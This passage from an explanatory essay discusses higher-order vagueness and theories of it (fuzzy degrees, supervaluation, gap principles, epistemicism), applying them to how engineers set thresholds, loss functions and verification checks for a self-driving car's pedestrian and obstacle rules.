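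Łukasiewicz's loss is an exception. It penalises only outputs that add up to more than 1, so it does not penalise 0.6 and 0.4. Shares cannot add up to more than 1 when each annotator picks one label, so this loss is the right one for them, although a network often learns nothing about a crisp exclusion from it. A fuzzy loss can represent vagueness if the developer chooses it for that purpose, but then it no longer pushes the network towards a definite label.

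### What a verifier must check after training

A network can have a low loss and still violate the constraint. The loss is usually an average, which can hide rare failures. If 999 boxes satisfy "not both" perfectly and one box gets 0.9 for both labels, the average product loss is 0.81 ÷ 1,000, or about 0.0008. The weight on the constraint loss also matters, because training can leave some violations in place if they lower the ordinary loss.

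Training also covers only some inputs. Van Krieken and colleagues note that evaluating "for every" on samples is unsound, because different samples give the same formula different truth values. A search for the worst alteration of a picture can fail to find it. Ślusarz and colleagues used random sampling instead of such a search in their small experiment, so their results provide little evidence about worst cases.

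A satisfied constraint can still have a positive loss. In the fuzzy logics that Ślusarz and colleagues studied, the false comparison "5 ≤ 3" gets a truth value above 0, so "not (5 ≤ 3)" gets a value below 1 although it is true. The loss therefore can't show whether a constraint is satisfied or violated, and a verifier has to check the crisp constraint with the thresholds and post-processing that the car will use.

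For "not both", one might prove that no input within ε of a given picture scores above 0.5 for both labels. Affeldt and colleagues list the usual proof methods, which include solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic and step-by-step division of the inputs into smaller regions. They also describe Vehicle, a tool that produces both the training loss and the verifier's input from a single specification, which prevents the developer from training for one property and proving another.

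Some constraints need no such proof. For example, a detector that reports only its highest-scoring class for each box can never report both "pedestrian" and "cyclist" for the same box. This constraint can hold for every possible input, unlike global robustness. If a solver corrects the outputs, the verifier must check the list of constraints and the program that applies them, but not the network's weights.

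The verifier still has to test whether the labels are right, because a detector that mislabels every person as a litter bin also satisfies the "not both" constraint. A correct annotation is enough to test the label of someone clearly on foot, but for the half-mounted cyclist, somebody must first decide which labels to accept.

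## Higher-order vagueness and whether the sharp boundary only moves

Anyone who accepts either label for the half-mounted cyclist must also decide who else to treat this way. We supposed that persons 300 to 700 in the row of 1,001 are borderline. Person 299 is then a clear pedestrian and person 300 is not, although they differ by only 70 grams of weight on the bicycle. Saying where the borderline cases begin is as hard as saying where the pedestrians end. This vagueness about which cases are borderline is called higher-order vagueness.

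The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on vagueness gives the example of twilight, which lies on the border between day and night, though nobody can say exactly when it begins. Bertrand Russell concluded in 1923 that we can't make a word precise by refusing to apply it in its penumbra, or borderline region, because "the penumbra is itself not accurately definable" (quoted in Dinis).

### Two boundaries in place of one

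Critics of three-valued semantics argue as follows:

1. A vague predicate has no sharp boundary.
2. A third value puts one sharp boundary between true and borderline, and another between borderline and false.
3. So a three-valued semantics misdescribes the predicate twice, whereas a two-valued semantics misdescribes it once.

Adding more truth values only adds more boundaries. Muthukrishnan (2024), in *Vagueness from the Breakdown of Fault-Tolerant Models*, explains why the problem recurs. If we make "borderline pedestrian" a category of its own, some people will be borderline cases between it and "pedestrian", and a new category for those people would have borderline cases too.

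The objection to fuzzy logic is that it draws a sharp boundary between degree 1 and anything less. Suppose persons 0 to 299 are pedestrians to degree 1, and the degree then falls evenly to 0 at person 701. Person 300 is a pedestrian to degree 0.998, so person 299 is the last who is fully a pedestrian. We avoided this earlier by letting the degree fall from the start of the row, but then person 1, who rests 70 grams on her bicycle, is already less than fully a pedestrian. There is also a sharp line between any degree and the degrees above it. The philosopher Mark Sainsbury objects that "you do not improve a bad idea by iterating it", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy.

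The encyclopedia also suggests an answer: fuzzy degrees may be a good approximation without being literally correct. In the same way, polygons with more sides are better models of a circle, even though no circle has straight sides. This works as long as small errors in the degrees have small effects. The difference between 1 and 0.998 hardly matters under Łukasiewicz's rules, but it can change a pass to a fail once somebody applies an acceptance threshold.

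The objection to supervaluation is that it only moves the sharp boundary, which now separates admissible from inadmissible sharpenings. If the admissible cut-offs for "obstacle" range from 5 to 15 cm, then 5 cm is admissible and 4.9 cm is not, yet "admissible" seems to be as vague as "obstacle".

### Intervals of degrees

Engineers who doubt that anyone can justify an exact degree sometimes use interval-valued membership, which assigns each object a range of degrees. Suppose person n is a pedestrian to a degree between 0.9 − n/1,000 and 1.1 − n/1,000, with both endpoints limited to the range 0 to 1. The half-mounted cyclist, person 600, gets the interval from 0.3 to 0.5.

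Intervals still leave sharp boundaries, because each interval has two exact ends. Suppose a checker counts someone as a pedestrian if her whole interval is above 0.5, as a non-pedestrian if it is all below 0.5, and otherwise as undecided. Persons 0 to 399 are then pedestrians, persons 400 to 600 are undecided, the last of them being the half-mounted cyclist, and the rest are non-pedestrians. Type-2 fuzzy sets give each possible degree a degree of its own, but the engineer still has to choose an exact function at the last level.

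Intervals can also lose the logical links between predicates. Suppose the half-mounted cyclist is a cyclist to a degree between 0.5 and 0.7, and a pedestrian to the remaining degree, between 0.3 and 0.5. If a program combines the lower ends and the upper ends separately, Łukasiewicz's "or" gives "pedestrian or cyclist" a value between 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 and 1. But on each of Smith's acceptable membership functions the two degrees add up to 1, so the phrase has degree 1. The interval is still useful as a record of how imprecise an estimate is.

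### The gap-principle argument

If "definitely a pedestrian" is vague, some people are borderline cases of it. We can keep adding "definitely", and each new phrase seems as vague as the one before. Delia Fara (2003), in *Gap Principles, Penumbral Consequence, and Infinitely Higher-Order Vagueness*, argued that this causes trouble for anyone who thinks borderline statements are neither true nor false.

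These theorists explain the apparent lack of a sharp boundary by saying that no definite pedestrian stands directly next to a definite non-pedestrian. With P for "is a pedestrian" and D for "definitely", the gap principle for "pedestrian" is

if D P(n), then not D not P(n + 1)

The gap principle for "definitely a pedestrian" has the same form, with one more D in front of each P:

if D D P(n), then not D not D P(n + 1)

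If vagueness never stops at some order, every such principle should be true. But a finite row cannot satisfy them all. Take four people, where person 1 is a pedestrian and person 4 is not. Cobreros (2011), in *Supervaluationism and Fara’s argument concerning higher-order vagueness*, sets out the reasoning in this way:

1. Person 4 is not a pedestrian, so she is definitely not one.
2. By the gap principle for "pedestrian", person 3 is not definitely a pedestrian. So it is definite that she is not definitely a pedestrian.
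3. By the gap principle for "definitely a pedestrian", D D P is false of person 2. So it is definitely false of her.
4. By the gap principle for D D P, D D D P is false of person 1.
5. But person 1 is a pedestrian, so she is definitely one, and adding "definitely" twice more makes D D D P true of her. This contradicts step 4.

In the row of 1,001, the same argument uses 1,000 gap principles. Fara asks us to imagine holding the first member of the row with our left hand and the last with our right. We must move the right hand to someone closer to the first member 1,000 times, once for each gap principle, but only 999 people stand between the ends.

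The argument depends on D-introduction, the rule that lets us infer "definitely φ" from φ. The rule is valid if "definitely" expresses supertruth. Fara notes that "definitely" could also mean "it is knowable that" or "it would not be misleading to assert that". On those readings the rule is easy to reject, since a statement can be true without being knowable.

### How supervaluationists can answer

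Cobreros rejects D-introduction by letting the set of admissible sharpenings vary from one sharpening to another. A sentence is then true relative to a sharpening if it is true under every sharpening that this one admits. Suppose the sharpening h = 10 admits cut-offs from 5 to 15 cm, and h = 15 admits cut-offs from 6 to 16 cm. An object 15.5 cm high is taller than every cut-off that h = 10 admits, so "it is an obstacle" is true relative to h = 10. "It is definitely an obstacle" is not, because "it is an obstacle" would also have to be true relative to h = 15, which admits the cut-off of 16 cm.

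In this logic, nobody can accept both "it is an obstacle" and "it is not definitely an obstacle", so rejecting the rule does not lead to that odd combination. The gap argument fails because one person can be a borderline case of both "definitely a pedestrian" and "definitely definitely a pedestrian", so we don't need a new person for each gap. Cobreros gives a model with four people in which all the relevant gap principles hold, even though "definitely" applies to the clear cases at both ends however often we repeat it.

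Fara thought a sentence could not be true unless the sentence stating that it is true was also true. Cobreros replies that this intuition has the same source as the conditional "if she is a pedestrian, she is definitely a pedestrian", which supervaluationists already reject. But rejecting the rule may not be enough, because Elia Zardini has derived a similar paradox without it, according to *Meta-inferences and Supervaluationism* (Incurvati and Schlöder, 2021).

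Incurvati and Schlöder keep D-introduction and reject the gap principles. They can't call the gap principle for "pedestrian" false, because that would imply that a definite pedestrian is next to a definite non-pedestrian, with no borderline case between them. They therefore assert neither the principle nor its negation, and they also rule out asserting of any particular pair that the sharp change happens there. This makes their logic of "definitely" weaker. One may still infer "definitely B" from the assertions "definitely, if A then B" and "definitely A", but the corresponding conditional is not a logical truth.

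Williamson's *Supervaluationism and good reasoning* (2018) builds on Fara's finding that supervaluationists lose some classical rules of proof, even in a language without "definitely", if good reasoning may rely on background assumptions as well as logic. Leaving "definitely" out of a specification therefore doesn't guarantee that those rules hold. All the classical rules do hold within each crisp version of the specification, so an engineer can avoid the problem by checking each version separately.

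A program that uses a fixed range of 5 to 15 cm also avoids Fara's contradiction, but it does so by giving up a gap principle. Its "definitely an obstacle" has a sharp boundary at 15 cm and so no borderline cases.

### Which premise to deny

Rosanna Keefe and Michael Tye deny premise 2, that their theories introduce sharp boundaries. Keefe, a supervaluationist, says that "admissible sharpening" is vague, so a theorist who describes the sharpenings is speaking a vague language. Describing the vagueness of that language takes another vague language, and so on without end. Tye, who uses three values, similarly says it is indeterminate whether "true", "false" and "borderline" cover every statement, so he is not committed to a last clear pedestrian. It is unclear why one should be able to describe vagueness in perfectly precise terms, though critics may feel that theories like these never fully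 explain it. The reply is less useful to a programmer, because a program that tests all admissible values of h must either include 4.9 or leave it out.

Smith can say that each acceptable membership function has its own last person of degree 1, and that no single function is the correct one. A sharp limit to the set of acceptable functions need not restore the problem, because every function in the set can still satisfy Smith's closeness principle, which requires only that statements about very similar people be close in truth. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he treats what others call higher-order vagueness as a distinct phenomenon with its own solution.

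Sainsbury accepts this objection and concludes that we should not describe vague words by dividing objects into sets. He compares falling under a vague concept to being attracted by a magnetic pole. Here the poles are someone walking and someone riding, and other people are drawn more or less strongly to each. This is a plausible account of how we use such words, but it doesn't determine what a car should do about a person halfway between the poles. A rule to brake above a certain strength of attraction has a sharp boundary again.

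Epistemicists deny premise 1. Williamson's margin for error also explains the higher orders. Suppose person 650 is the last pedestrian. One can then know that someone is a pedestrian up to person 649 at most, and know that one knows it up to person 648 at most. Each further "one knows that" lowers the limit by at least one person, so every order has its own sharp boundary, and nobody can find any of them. This explanation is very simple, but it has the strange consequence that after 651 repetitions of "one knows that", the resulting claim is not true even of person 0, who is walking beside her bicycle.

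Kit Fine's 2020 account also avoids the charge, because it counts nobody as borderline taken alone and so has no set of borderline cases that could have edges. If we classify everyone in the row in turn, we must suspend judgement somewhere, but no particular person requires it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to the bubble in a spirit level, which we can move but not get rid of. Fine denies the long conjunction "person 0 is or is not a pedestrian, and person 1 is or is not a pedestrian, and so on", since it implies a sharp cut-off, but he does not deny any one of its conjuncts. Williamson objects that the resulting logic rejects even more innocent inferences than intuitionistic logic, a weaker rival of classical logic.

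Fine's idea suggests requiring a classifier to call person 0 a pedestrian and person 1,000 a cyclist, and to return both labels for at least one person in between. A tester can check this without deciding where the borderline cases begin. But a classifier could meet the requirement by returning both labels for only one person, or for everyone except the two at the ends.

### Whether higher-order vagueness exists

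Wright (2010), in *The Illusion of Higher-Order Vagueness*, objects that philosophers treat higher-order vagueness as a basic fact and criticise theories merely for failing to explain it. He thinks it is an illusion that arises from misunderstanding ordinary vagueness, and in later work he concludes that there are no definite borderline cases. Psychological evidence gives him some support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Diana Raffman's finding that a minority of fluent speakers draw a sharp line between yellow and orange, which suggests that treating a case as borderline is optional. Speakers also don't normally talk about borderline borderline cases.

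Defenders reply that people avoid repeating "borderline" because it is confusing, just as they avoid long chains of "knows that". They also point out that "borderline" can itself generate a sorites paradox. Someone who recognises no borderline cases of "noonish" arguably hasn't learned the word. The evidence about yellow and orange shows that some people classify without a middle category. It does not show that people who use one could say where it begins.

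If Wright is correct, a theory of meaning needs no boundary around the borderline cases, but an engineer still has to draw one for any specification that treats borderline objects differently from clear ones.

### Who draws the line in practice

Every procedure that ends in a definite verdict has a sharp boundary, and somebody chooses the number that determines where it runs.

| Number | Where the sharp line falls | Who sets it | On what ground |
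|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance threshold, such as 0.95 | between degrees of "obstacle" that a car may ignore and those it may not | whoever accepts the safety case | how much shortfall is tolerable |
| Range of sharpenings, such as 5 to 15 cm | at the ends of the range | the specification writer or regulator | clear cases beyond each end, which do not determine the exact ends |
| Annotator quota, such as 0.5 or 0.8 | at a share of votes | whoever compiles the dataset | how often annotators slip, and how bad a missed person is |
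| Abstention cost, such as 0.3 | at the probability below which the classifier gives no label | the company that operates the car | the harm of a refusal compared with that of a wrong label |
| Robustness distance, such as 2/255 | at the edge of each tested neighbourhood | the developer or verifier | which changes should make no difference, or simply what a benchmark uses |

None of these grounds is a fact about the meaning of "pedestrian" or "obstacle" that fixes the exact number, but some are better than others. A company can estimate and defend the cost of a refusal, whereas a robustness distance copied from a benchmark may be unrelated to how the car's camera performs in rain.

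### When moving the line is progress

Engineers can admit that they have only moved the boundary and still defend the move if it makes the remaining errors smaller. Physicists do something similar when a simple model of a pendulum becomes inaccurate for large swings. Muthukrishnan points out that no principle fixes the exact swing at which the simple model fails. He argues that we then introduce a further model for the cases where the first fails, and that its limits are vague too.

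For the car, we can measure errors by the loss they cause. Suppose that stopping causes a loss of 1 unit, and that driving over an object x cm high causes a loss of (x − 4) ÷ 6 units, or zero if x is 4 or less. The two losses are equal at 10 cm. If the car must brake for everything above 10 cm, it will treat objects of 9.9 cm and 10.1 cm differently, but driving over the taller one would add only about 0.017 units of loss compared with stopping. The designer does not have to claim that the meaning of "obstacle" changes at 10 cm. Chow's rule for abstention has the same advantage, because answering and abstaining have equal expected losses at its threshold.

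Now suppose that the engineers use the range from 5 to 15 cm, and a critic doubts that both ends are in the right place. They widen the range to run from 4 to 16 cm, so that the ends lie among clearer cases. The effect depends on whether the rule is "brake for obstacles", which must hold under every sharpening, or the pair of rules with "definitely":

| Height of object | "Brake for obstacles", 5 to 15 cm | "Brake for obstacles", 4 to 16 cm | "Definitely" rules, 5 to 15 cm | "Definitely" rules, 4 to 16 cm |
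|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 cm | no duty to brake | no duty to brake | must not brake | must not brake |
| 4.5 cm | no duty to brake | must brake | must not brake | may brake |
| 10 cm | must brake | must brake | may brake | may brake |
| 15.5 cm | must brake | must brake | must brake | may brake |
| 17 cm | must brake | must brake | must brake | must brake |

For "brake for obstacles", the change forces the car to stop for an object of 4.5 cm, with a loss of 1 unit, when driving over it would lose 0.08. For the rules with "definitely", the change permits the car to drive over an object of 15.5 cm, with a loss of 1.92 units, when stopping would lose 1. In both cases, the avoidable loss can be 0.92 units. On these figures, the wider range makes the specification worse, although its ends are harder to dispute. Partial specifications had a similar problem when the undecided region was too wide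 and included clear cases.

Widening the range can be an improvement if the loss from stopping varies. When that loss is c units, the break-even height is 4 + 6c cm. On a quiet street with nobody behind, c might be 1/6, which gives 5 cm. On a busy motorway it might be 11/6, which gives 15 cm. Between 5 and 15 cm, the right action therefore depends on traffic. If the company extends the car's use to roads where c may be anything from 0 to 2, the range becomes 4 to 16 cm. The rules with "definitely" should then use the wider range, because somewhere on those roads the old rules would require the action with the greater loss. The engineers should also require the car to use the break-even height for the road it is on. Otherwise it could drive over a 15.5 cm object on a quiet street.

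The defence also requires that whoever chooses the line be entitled to choose it. A manufacturer may decide how much wear on its own tyres to accept for a smoother ride. It has no such authority over the risk to a motorcyclist behind the car, so a regulator would have to set or approve the weight given to that risk.

Critics can rightly reply that costs are uncertain too, so the doubt about where to draw the line returns, but its consequences are limited. If the engineers misjudge c by 0.1, the threshold moves by 0.6 cm, and choosing the wrong action for an object in that gap wastes at most 0.1 units.
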